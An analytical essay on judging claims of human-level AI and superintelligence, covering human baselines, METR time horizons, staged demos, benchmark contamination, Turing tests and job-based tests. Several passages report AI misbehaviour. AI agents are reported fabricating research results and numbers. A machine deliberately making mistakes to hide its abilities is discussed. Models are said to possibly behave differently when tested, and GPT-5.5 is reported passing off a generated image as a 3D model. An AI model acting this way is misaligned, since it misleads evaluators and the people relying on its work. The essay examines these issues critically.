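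The result is still impressive. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, did better than the best of the 21 doctors even without Microsoft's additions. The evidence supports the claim that MAI-DxO is much better than a generalist working alone at hard written cases, but it doesn't yet support any claim about medicine as hospitals practise it.

### Badly made baselines

Microsoft's baseline is better than most. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi et al., 2023) examined SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two well-known benchmarks of language understanding on which computers had supposedly overtaken people. It found that the people and the systems had often not taken the same test. On some tasks, the people had answered only a small sample of the questions, while the systems had answered all of them. Some answers in the key were wrong, and the benchmarks'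 creators had published little about who the people were or how well they had been paid and instructed.

The models in that study are long obsolete, but the arithmetic still applies. If people get 85 out of 100 sampled questions right, their true rate could easily be anywhere from 78% to 92%, so a system that scores 89% on the full set may or may not be better. Errors in the answer key distort the comparison more subtly. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a person who knows the subject perfectly scores about 95%. A system that has learned the habits of whoever wrote the key can score higher by repeating their mistakes.

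The human score depends on how researchers combine people's answers. Five people who are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, have an average score of 80%. If the researchers take a majority vote on each question, the score is 94%. A system that scores 90% is therefore superhuman if the researchers use the average, but not if they use the majority vote.

Wei and colleagues examined 115 human baselines from tests of more recent models in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025). They concluded that the usual methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to support many claims of superhuman performance. They offer a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline. Much of it is routine in psychology, such as reporting who was recruited and how uncertain the result is. Many AI researchers skip these steps, probably because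 skilled people are expensive to hire.

### Hours of skilled work

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses people as a ruler instead of a pass mark. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it had skilled people do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and timed them. It then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model, which amounts to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

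Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β describes how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The horizon therefore measures how difficult the tasks are for people, not how long the model works, which may be only minutes.

In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. An exam that the earlier and later models all passed would not show that growth.

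Succeeding half the time is a low standard for many jobs. If β is 1, which is roughly what the 2025 results imply, a model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours. It reaches 99% only on tasks of 16 minutes or less. The same model might therefore be described as able to do three days of skilled work or only a quarter of an hour, depending on the success rate required.

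The horizon also depends on which humans are timed. When METR compared its contractors with the people who maintained a piece of software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. Work that takes a contractor ten hours may therefore take somebody who knows the code between half an hour and two hours. The horizon also varies with the kind of task, and a model with a 27-hour horizon in software might have a much shorter one in contract law.

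The scale has no upper limit in principle, but placing a task on it requires timing a skilled person who completes it. This is expensive when tasks take weeks, and impossible when no human has ever completed the work. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, for example, can't be placed on the scale because nobody has done it.

### Whether any test can show a match

Aliman and Kester argue that nobody could do the comparison well, even without the problems above. A library holds most of what humanity knows, and nobody thinks it is as intelligent as humanity. They conclude that a machine can't show equal intelligence by repeating or recombining what a civilization knows. Only new and better explanations would count, but a machine that produced those would have gone beyond the civilization, so the evidence would show a difference rather than a match. On this view, a claim of superintelligence can be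 tested but a claim of human-level AI can't. They make the argument in terms borrowed from cosmology, and Aliman's *Condensation of Algorithmic Supremacy Claims* lays out the steps most fully.

They are right about bare repetition, but few tests ask only for that. A student who solves an unfamiliar problem with familiar theory has done something a library can't do, and teachers reasonably take it as a sign of intelligence. Nearly everyone alive would fail the stricter standard, because they have never produced a new scientific explanation. Aliman answers that people are free to decline or sabotage a test, so their failure to produce explanations proves nothing, whereas algorithms make no free choices. But this answer assumes a deep difference between people and algorithms, and whether that difference exists is a large part of what the test was supposed to find out.

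The claim about recombination is weaker. Aliman and Kester discount recombination because it is based on knowledge that the civilization already has, but so is nearly every great discovery. Einstein built general relativity on geometry that Riemann had worked out about sixty years earlier, and Darwin took part of the idea of natural selection from Malthus's essay on population. If those still count as new explanations, somebody has to judge when a recombination is original enough. For example, Claude's chain of theta lifts used an existing tool in a way that apparently nobody had thought of. Mathematicians could disagree about whether the chain is a recombination or a new idea, and the argument includes no way to settle the question.

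It's also doubtful that only explanations count. Calming a frightened patient and negotiating a treaty both take intelligence, and neither produces a theory. If we define "intelligence" as the power to create explanations, the claim is true by definition, but the conclusion applies only to intelligence in that sense. An employer who asks whether a system is as good as a human negotiator is asking about something else.

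The last step, from new explanations to a difference in intelligence, is the least convincing. Two civilizations meeting for the first time might each know things the other doesn't, and go on surprising each other about equally often over the next century. They would have good reason to think themselves evenly matched. A machine could likewise show that it was evenly matched with humanity by making 20 major discoveries in a decade in which people, working without it, made 20 of similar importance. Aliman's own procedure seems to allow for this result. The candidate must show first that it can produce such explanations at all, as every civilization can, and then that it can do so faster than people. A machine that passed only the first test would look a lot like humanity's equal.

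A more modest version of the argument holds up, which is that a high score on problems people have already solved is weak evidence that a system could go further than they have. This limits what Microsoft's 304 cases can show, since doctors had solved all of them, but it doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unsolved.

### What human comparisons are good for

A hospital manager deciding whether to buy MAI-DxO needs to know whether patients would be better off than they are with the present staff. Knowing the largest maze it could solve would be little help. Similarly, employers choosing between software and a new employee would want to know the cost of each acceptable piece of work.

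For a regulator, the right baseline is the care patients would have without the system. In a remote district where patients can see only one generalist, specialists in Boston are irrelevant, and 36% is close to the right figure. Nori and colleagues mention clinicians in remote and under-resourced places as likely to benefit. In a teaching hospital, the 36% figure would be misleading. The regulator can consistently approve the system for the district and refuse it for the hospital, because whether it is "human-level" depends on the care already available as well as on the system.

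Forecasters need an event they can date. People could argue for decades over whether AI had reached human level, but they could settle within weeks whether a public model had passed 100 hours on a fixed set of METR's tasks.

Most of the trouble with "human-level" comes from not specifying which humans, which tasks and which tools. With those details, Microsoft's result is that on 304 published cases, simulated in text, MAI-DxO found the diagnosis 83% of the time, and generalists working alone with reference works found it 36% of the time. This doesn't show whether the cases are a good guide to hospital work, or how the system would do on much harder ones. More precise wording can't answer those questions, which need different tests.

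Any test for superintelligence has to include a comparison with humans, because Bostrom defines superintelligence by one. The November claim, specified in the same way as Microsoft's result, compares Claude and one expert mathematician with nearly the whole profession, but on a single theorem.

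## Faked, staged and misleading evidence

Microsoft's 83% is informative only if MAI-DxO really scored 83%, without hidden help, on cases it had not already seen. Most people who hear a figure like this can't check any of that. Some people fabricate evidence by inventing results, data or whole papers. Others stage it by editing a demonstration or hiding the humans who helped. A score can also be genuine but not mean what its publisher claims, which is usually the hardest problem to notice.

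### Fabricated results

In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released a paper about a company that had given AI tools to its researchers. The paper claimed that teams with AI produced 44% more new materials and filed 39% more patents than teams without it, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* reports that two of MIT's leading economists praised the paper, and that the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress referred to it. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Privacy laws prevent the university from publishing what its review found, according to MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, so outsiders don't know how the data came about.

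Toner-Rodgers's paper relied on numbers that readers could not trace to an experiment, with no need for deepfakes. AI now makes papers like that easy to produce. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied 15 unpublished ideas for follow-up research, and nine AI agents each wrote a paper on every idea. The agents had been asked to do honest research, but 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which studies the same papers, notes that the judge was also an AI model, GPT-6 Astra. It graded every paper four times. Some of the 114 verdicts may be wrong, but the failure rate would still be worrying unless a great many of them were.

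Fake video is also hard to detect. In *AI-Generated Video Shared To Show a Race*, Anika K (2026) reported on a clip that circulated in August 2026 and supposedly showed a race at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. AI-detection tools failed to flag it, and it was confirmed as fake only because its creator admitted making it with AI. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection* that the best detectors fail on fake faces refined with a commercial chatbot. Passing a detector is therefore weak evidence that a video is real.

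### Staged demonstrations

In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model appeared to watch a man's hands and chat with him about what he was doing. Gemini had actually received still images and typed prompts. In one scene it seemed to recognize a game of rock, paper, scissors from the gestures alone, but the typed prompt had included the hint that it was a game. Google had disclosed that it shortened the answers and cut the delays. The model had produced answers like those in the video, but under much easier conditions than the video implied.

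In September 2024 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer announced Reflection 70B as the best open-source language model in the world. Outsiders who downloaded it could not reproduce the advertised scores. Shumer's team then offered access to a version on its own servers, which did better. Users found signs that this version was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. The team denied this and blamed a bug in its scoring code for some of the inflated results.

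When a robot demonstration relies on hidden help, the help is usually a person operating the robot remotely. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots danced, served guests and talked with them. Reporters later established that people had been operating the robots remotely for much of the evening, according to *テスラが人型ロボットOptimusの遠隔操作によるデモを自律動作であるかのように披露した*, a page on 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, an anonymous Japanese site that summarizes press reports. An Nvidia executive defended the show by saying that remote operation is itself difficult. That is true, but the audience thought the robots were acting autonomously.

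Robot makers still often don't say whether the robot in a video is acting by itself. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten of their videos on 28 October 2026 and found that five didn't say and three did, all three from one company, Figure. Neither an autonomy label nor the lack of one proves whether somebody was steering the robot. Authentic footage doesn't prove it either, as Ubergizmo's *That Terminator Fight Looks Real, But Autonomy Is The Real Question* (2026) points out about a viral clip of a man facing a tall humanoid robot.

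A developer can also stage a benchmark result by entering a different system from the one it releases. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 did very well on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The site's operators then said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder reports that the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks. Every score in a table assembled that way can be real even though no single model achieved them all.

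### Genuine scores that mislead

Researchers call a test contaminated when a model's training text includes the test's questions and answers. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 30% of the test's tasks and can solve 60% of similar tasks it has never seen. It will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%, which overstates its ability by 12 points even if nobody cheated.

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. It consists of 500 faults that people reported in open-source software. The model gets the report and the code and writes a repair, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI put this version together in 2024, and for a time nearly every AI developer quoted its scores. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped quoting them.

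OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce details that should not have been available to them. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the official fix, including the line numbers.

The tests were also faulty. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected correct repairs because they did not use a particular name that the task description never mentioned. In one such task, GPT-5.2 worked out the name by recalling the release notes of a later version of the software. The flawed tests therefore lowered the scores of models that had not memorized the answers, while a model that had could still pass. If only such a model could pass those 82 tasks, the others could not score above about 84%, and the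 record at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI has a stake in which tests people use, but the research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark itself, agrees with its verdict. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Contamination can also come from unpublished material. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Two mathematicians who had been using OpenAI's software to work on the problem accused the company of going through their logs to solve it first. According to *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI denied this but said it could not rule out that anonymized data from their sessions had helped improve its models. That would not make the solution less correct, but a model that had learned from the mathematicians' unpublished attempts would deserve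 less credit for originality.

Selective reporting can inflate a model's score even if the model never saw the test data in training. On Chatbot Arena, a developer could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 models there shortly before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck affected scores, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models scored between them.

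LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the company that runs the site, objects that the two scores were within each other's margin of error. They were, but random error is the reason that publishing only the best score inflates the result. The margins were about 21 points each way, which implies a typical random error of about 11 points if they are the usual 95% margins. A developer who entered 27 identical copies and published the highest score could then expect it to be about 20 points too high. The company's better reply is that new votes keep coming in after a model's release and gradually reduce the effect of luck. It estimates the benefit at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, falling towards zero. An 11-point lead is small, since a model with that lead wins only about 51.6% of its comparisons, but it can still decide which model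 ranks first on launch day, when most of the headlines appear.

Developers can also change launch-day scores after publishing them. Forlini found that OpenAI changed the published scores of its Astra model several times within hours of announcing it, in some cases raising Astra's scores and lowering Anthropic's. OpenAI called the changes routine and pointed out that some of Astra's scores had gone down.

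Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is taking a test.

### Does a claim need a new explanation?

Besides evidence, which can be forged, Aliman and Kester require a new and better explanation of what intelligence is and why an algorithm can have it. In *Condensation of Algorithmic Supremacy Claims*, Aliman bases this requirement on the philosophy of Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute theories but never prove them. She also cites the philosopher Danny Frederick and the physicist David Deutsch, who later worked in Popper's tradition.

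Deutsch (2016), in *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory*, argues that an experiment alone cannot refute a theory. An awkward result only makes the theory "problematic". In his view, scientists should provisionally reject the theory when they also have a rival that explains the same things well, including the new result. He calls an explanation bad to the extent that it seems not to account for the facts, conflicts with other good explanations, or could easily be adapted to account for anything.

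In 2011, an experiment in Italy seemed to show particles travelling faster than light. No good rival to relativity predicted this, so hardly anyone gave relativity up. Physicists looked for a mistake, much as Deutsch recommends, and months later the experimenters found a loose cable. Aliman wants the same caution about AI. She thinks that, according to the best current explanations, human creativity is not an algorithm, so people should respond to an impressive demonstration by looking for a mistake.

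That is good advice about a single surprising result, but it asks for too much as a general rule. Doctors had seen aspirin relieve pain in a great many patients for more than 70 years before anyone worked out how, and the missing explanation was no reason to doubt them. By Bostrom's definition, a claim of superintelligence is likewise about what a system can do. Aliman's *Epistemic Doom In The Deepfake Era* lists 16 statements that some kind of machine intelligence or consciousness is impossible, and requires the claimant to refute them all with a better theory of intelligence, consciousness and creativity. A machine could outperform humanity at every task anyone could think of and still fail this test because its makers had no theory of consciousness.

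Explanations can also be fabricated. Toner-Rodgers's paper offered a plausible one: AI suggested the materials, and the best scientists gained most because they could tell which suggestions were worth testing. Economists found this convincing, and it may even be true, but the data were still bad, and the explanation probably made them more believable.

Aliman argues that people should judge an explanation by its content, regardless of who or what wrote it. She is right that explanations have an advantage over videos here, because a reader who follows an argument can look for flaws in it without trusting the author. But this works only for the reasoning, so if the explanation depends on measurements, somebody still has to check whether they are real.

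Some evidence is hard to fake no matter who supplies it. Suppose a company announces that its system can quickly break enormous numbers into their prime factors. A sceptic can multiply two 500-digit primes and send the company only the product. If the company returns the right primes an hour later, the sceptic needs no theory of intelligence to know that it can do something extraordinary. Machine-checked proofs and new compounds that strangers can make and test are also hard to produce and easy to check. The real gap in such evidence, which a theory of intelligence wouldn't fill either, is that it doesn't show whether a machine or a person did the work.

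Deutsch writes that a crucial test needs at least two good explanations of the same facts, and that ideally every possible result counts against all but one of them. This idea is more useful to testers than the one Aliman takes from his paper. For a high benchmark score, the rival explanations might be that the model has the ability being tested, that it had seen the answers, that people helped it, or that the developer published the best of 50 attempts. New questions help distinguish ability from memory, because a model that relied on memory should do much worse on them. Responding to every such test with "they must have faked that too" is a bad explanation by Deutsch's standard, because it could account for any result.

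### What each remedy protects against

Sealed questions protect against contamination, and developers already use them. OpenAI recommends having experts write tests privately, and protecting published tests with passwords and canary strings. Canary strings are unusual sequences of characters placed in a test's files so that developers can find the files and keep them out of the training data. They work only if developers look for them. A company whose model runs on its own servers receives every question a tester sends, so it is safest to assume that each question can be used only once. Secrecy also means that people have to trust the examiner instead of the developer. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is about the risks when private organizations hide some or all of how they evaluate models.

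Registering a prediction in advance protects against selective reporting. The developer states publicly which version it will test, on what, and what score would count as failure. Otherwise it could run 20 tests, each with a 5% chance of a lucky pass, and have a 64% chance of at least one success to announce. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials not registered in advance, but no comparable rule binds AI companies. Chatbot Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force since April 2026, offers partial protection. It bars developers from stopping the test of a public model once it has begun, and a model's pre-release scores count as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. But developers may still test several unreleased versions privately and withdraw them.

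Tests run by outsiders are the best protection against staging, and they are common. They work best when the outsiders can download the model, which is how people exposed Reflection 70B. When the model stays on the company's servers, outsiders can choose the questions but can't see what produces the answers. Arena makes developers confirm in writing that a model they tested early is the one they will release, and removes it from the rankings if it differs, but this rule would not expose a developer who cheated carefully.

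Full logs protect against invented work. The agents in *Into the Unknown* had to hand in their whole working directory, so the judge could check whether each number in a paper matched a recorded output. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which automated reviewers that read only the manuscripts rated the best AI agent's papers as highly as the average human submission to a leading conference. The papers looked worse when reviewers could also examine the code and data. Logs would also help with the November claim, because a complete record of Alpöge's work with Claude would show who suggested the theta lifts.

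People can forge logs, but digital signatures and hashes make that harder. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing anything in the file changes the string. If Alpöge had published a hash of each day's log that evening, nobody could have rewritten the log in November without detection. A forecaster can also publish a hash of a secret prediction and reveal the prediction later, but has to reveal every prediction registered this way, because anyone who registers all 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions is certain to have one that is entirely right. A signature adds proof of who issued the file. Some cameras already sign their photographs, but signed records of AI tests are still mostly a proposal. Neither technique shows that a file's contents are true. For example, a valid signature on a film of a robot doesn't rule out that a person was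 controlling the robot remotely.

The most ambitious proposal is a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular score. The developer would publish a hash of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. After the test, it would issue a proof that those weights, given those questions, led to those answers. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. This would have ruled out both Meta's customized entry and a hidden switch to Claude. Researchers have made it work for small models, but producing the proof takes vastly more computing than running the model, and no leading developer is known to publish its scores this way. The proof also wouldn't reveal contamination, since it would be valid even if the model had memorized every answer.

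## The Turing test and tests based on human jobs

Sealed questions and full logs can show that a system earned its score, but testers still have to decide what to test. The best-known proposals test for things that people do, such as chatting, studying, making coffee and earning a living. Aliman and Kester list six: the Turing test, the robot college student, the employment test, the coffee test, the Ikea test and the modern Turing test. Their proposers wanted to recognize human-level AI, but a superintelligence should presumably pass them too.

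### The imitation game

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and then says which is the person. Both witnesses try to be chosen. Turing never set a pass mark, but he predicted that by about 2000 the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. People have often treated this prediction as a standard under which a machine passes if it fools 30% of interrogators. On that basis, the organizers of a 2014 contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed by convincing 33% of the judges that it was human. Its programmers had given it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Odesa so that judges would forgive its mistakes.

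Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, set a stricter standard. In their study, first released in 2025, a machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants, who took turns as interrogator and human witness. Each interrogator had five minutes and saw both conversations side by side. Some models got a "persona", meaning instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could catch a weak machine. They analysed 1,023 games, and later ran 396 more that lasted 15 minutes.

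| Machine | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

The 30% standard is so low that ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, almost met it by winning 27% of its five-minute games with the online participants.

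GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, but it should have won only about half if nobody could tell it from a person. An interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time, so there was a detectable difference that interrogators misread. Jones and Bergen reply that some people also seem more human than others. That is true, but it means the game measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person.

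In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) repeated the game in Finnish. They expected the model to fail, since models see much less Finnish than English in training and everyday Finnish differs markedly from formal Finnish. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions for playing a human. Of 36 judges, 17 picked the human, 16 picked the model and three were too unsure for their answers to count, so the model passed. Judges who relied on language did worst, often because they took slang as a sign of a human.

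A pass in this study means that the judges did not do significantly better than chance, which is easier to achieve with few judges. With 36 judges, the result is compatible with a true success rate of nearly two-thirds for the judges. The self-written instructions are still interesting, because ChatGPT 5.2 seems to have figured out what appearing human would take. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as saying that the models he tested could appear human but were perhaps less able to figure that out.

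A machine can lose the game by answering too well, so a superintelligence could win only by hiding the abilities that the test is supposed to reveal. Turing explained that a machine built for the game would make mistakes on purpose. In his sample conversation, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the reply comes after about 30 seconds and is too low by 100. In Jones and Bergen's study, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and they were unusually accurate when they judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something. An interrogator who asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and got one would know at once which witness was the machine.

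### Coffee, furniture and a degree

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed the coffee test, in which a machine must enter an average American home it has never seen, find the coffee machine, coffee, water and a mug, and make a cup of coffee. Robots have managed parts of this. In January 2024 the humanoid Figure 01 operated a Keurig coffee machine after learning from videos of people doing it. In 2025 researchers at the University of Edinburgh built a robotic arm that followed conversational instructions to make coffee and adjusted when something in the kitchen changed. Neither robot had to enter an unfamiliar home and find the mugs.

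In the flat-pack furniture test, or Ikea test, an AI sees the parts and instructions for a piece of furniture and then controls a robot that assembles it. Accounts differ on who thought of the test. At MIT in 2013, a team of robots assembled an Ikea Lack table in ten minutes without human help. They had no instructions and worked out the order of assembly from the shapes of the parts. The test doesn't specify which piece of furniture counts, and a wardrobe with sliding doors would be much harder than a Lack table, which is a top and four legs.

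Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, suggested a test in which a robot enrols at a university, takes the same classes as the human students and passes if it earns a degree. Language models do well on many written exams, but no robot is known to have graduated this way. Laboratory classes and group projects would probably be the hardest parts.

The newest evidence suggests that working in an unfamiliar house is harder for robots than making coffee. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, but mostly in limited settings. They can do little of the work of nurses or general repairers, even under tightly controlled conditions. They are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. Progress looks faster in simulation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*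 reports that the model scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics benchmark, where three other models scored between 28% and 39%.

When a robot fails to make coffee, the cause may be its hands rather than its intelligence. Engineers could establish a baseline by having a person control the same robot remotely. If the person can make coffee with it and the AI can't, the hands are good enough.

### A million dollars

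Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, proposed a "modern Turing test" in 2023. Someone gives an AI $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million within a few months by selling things online, with very little human help. Nobody seems to have published a successful full attempt.

The test requires many skills, since the AI would have to find a product, deal with manufacturers and advertise. Few people could pass it, but luck also affects the result. A program that staked the whole $100,000 on a fair bet paying tenfold would have a 10% chance of passing, and launching a fashionable product is partly a bet of this kind. A developer could run many such programs and show the press only a winner. Three passes in three announced attempts would be much better evidence, because a program making such bets would have only a one in a thousand chance of achieving that. Auditors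 would also have to find out who the customers were, since a developer could arrange for friends to buy the goods.

### Freelance projects as an employment test

Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed the employment test in 2005. A system passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, to an acceptable standard. He suggested measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do, which is more useful than a pass or fail result. Nobody has run the test on the whole economy.

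Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built something close to it for work done at a computer. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and dropped those that didn't suit a standard test, such as on-location photography, which is physical, and tutoring, which involves talking to a client. They bought finished projects from freelancers, added some from elsewhere, and kept 240 in 23 categories. Each project consists of the client's brief, the files that came with it and the professional's finished work. In one, the client wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers keep 230 of the projects secret and use those for scoring.

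Three evaluators independently judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's, and the majority decides. The score, or automation rate, is the percentage of projects that the AI completes to this standard.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Many of the failures were crude, with some agents handing in corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of that gain may have come from a better setup, which gave each model up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticized its drafts. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice as much as the other models in Anthropic's comparison.

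The evaluators in the original study agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each accepted one project in 40 at random would agree 95% of the time. It is more reassuring that the researchers audited every AI deliverable that evaluators had marked as a success. They expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex, so the figure would be worth publishing again now that a model succeeds on two projects in five.

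Replacing the human evaluators with an AI model works badly. The Center for AI Safety tuned an automated judge to match the human verdicts on older models, then tried it on newer ones. The judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while people had given it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and deliver realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator instead, and its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges still have trouble using professional software.

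If two freelancers were equally good and the evaluators never declared a tie, each would win half the time. Fable 5.2 may therefore be closer to an ordinary professional than its score of 41.3% makes it seem, at least on average. Its abilities are probably uneven, though. In the July results, the models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, unlike in METR's software tasks. They took minutes to finish some coding work that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

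Holding a job also differs from completing a commission with a written brief. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research. The models had to gather the context themselves, and the researchers applied the standards they expect of human work. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the successors of both, and none met the standard for employees.

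### What a pass or a failure is worth

Aliman and Kester call the six tests interesting but object that they are "tailored to only subsets of humanity". A machine can win the imitation game by beating one witness at a time and earn a degree by keeping up with a class of students. Aliman and Kester want the baseline to be all of present-day civilization, so in their view passing these tests could not establish superintelligence.

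The size of the baseline is only part of the problem. The coffee test is also too easy to show great intelligence. Eight billion people can't make much better coffee in a stranger's kitchen than one person can, so comparing the robot with all of humanity would hardly make the test harder. An employment test that included every job would cover most of what civilization does, and no individual human could pass it. But it requires only acceptable work in each job, so a system could pass without being better than the best people at anything.

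A failure can still be evidence against a claim of superintelligence, and it is often stronger evidence than a pass would be for the claim. Suppose a superintelligence with a decent robot body would pass the coffee test 99% of the time, and a merely competent system 50% of the time. A pass then roughly doubles the odds that the system is superintelligent, while a failure divides them by 50. One failed coffee test wouldn't be enough to reject the claim, but failures across many kinds of work would be.

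A system may fail the imitation game because it had poor instructions or because it won't pretend to be a person, and neither is a sign of low intelligence. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when researchers gave it a persona, and the same model won 36% without one.

Judged by the requirements for a good framework, the tests have different strengths:

| Test | Tasks and baseline explicit | Range above the best humans | Hard to fake | Repeatable by outsiders |
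|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | partly, since the pass mark varies | no | yes, if outsiders run it | yes |
| Coffee, furniture and student tests | partly, since homes, furniture and degrees vary | no | only with witnesses present | only with access to the robot |
| Modern Turing test | partly, since the rules are loose | yes, in dollars | only with audited accounts | yes, at $100,000 a run |
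| Employment test, as the Remote Labor Index | yes | barely | mostly | only in part, since most projects are secret |

The Remote Labor Index can measure performance somewhat above its human baseline because evaluators also compare AI systems with one another. These comparisons can continue after every system has outperformed the professional freelancers. But evaluators would then be choosing, usually in less than half an hour, between two pieces of work that were both better than the freelancer's.

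All the tests do poorly on the remaining requirement, that a test can provide evidence either for or against the claim. Failure can be evidence against superintelligence, but a system only as good as a competent person could also get a perfect record.

Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% is the most useful result for assessing the November claim. A superintelligence should match a single freelancer nearly every time, apart from errors in the judging. Fable 5.2 fell short on 59% of the projects, across many kinds of work, so it is very unlikely to be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. Musk didn't name a system, and the version of Claude that worked on the Riemann proof may not have been Fable 5.2, so outsiders would have to give that version the same projects. This argument may not hold for long, since the best score rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in about four months. If a later model reaches 98%,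 the index will no longer be evidence against the claim, but it won't confirm the claim either.

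## Levels of AGI and scores against a human profile

A score of 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index doesn't show where a system would rank among people or how evenly its abilities are spread. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a group led by the Center for AI Safety have each proposed a scale for tracking AI progress in more detail. All three scales were designed with AGI in mind, so superintelligence appears only as the top level, if at all.

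### DeepMind's grid

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks it does that well, rated as either narrow or general. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below are from the paper and date from 2023.

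| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none given | calculators | online platforms where people do small jobs |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
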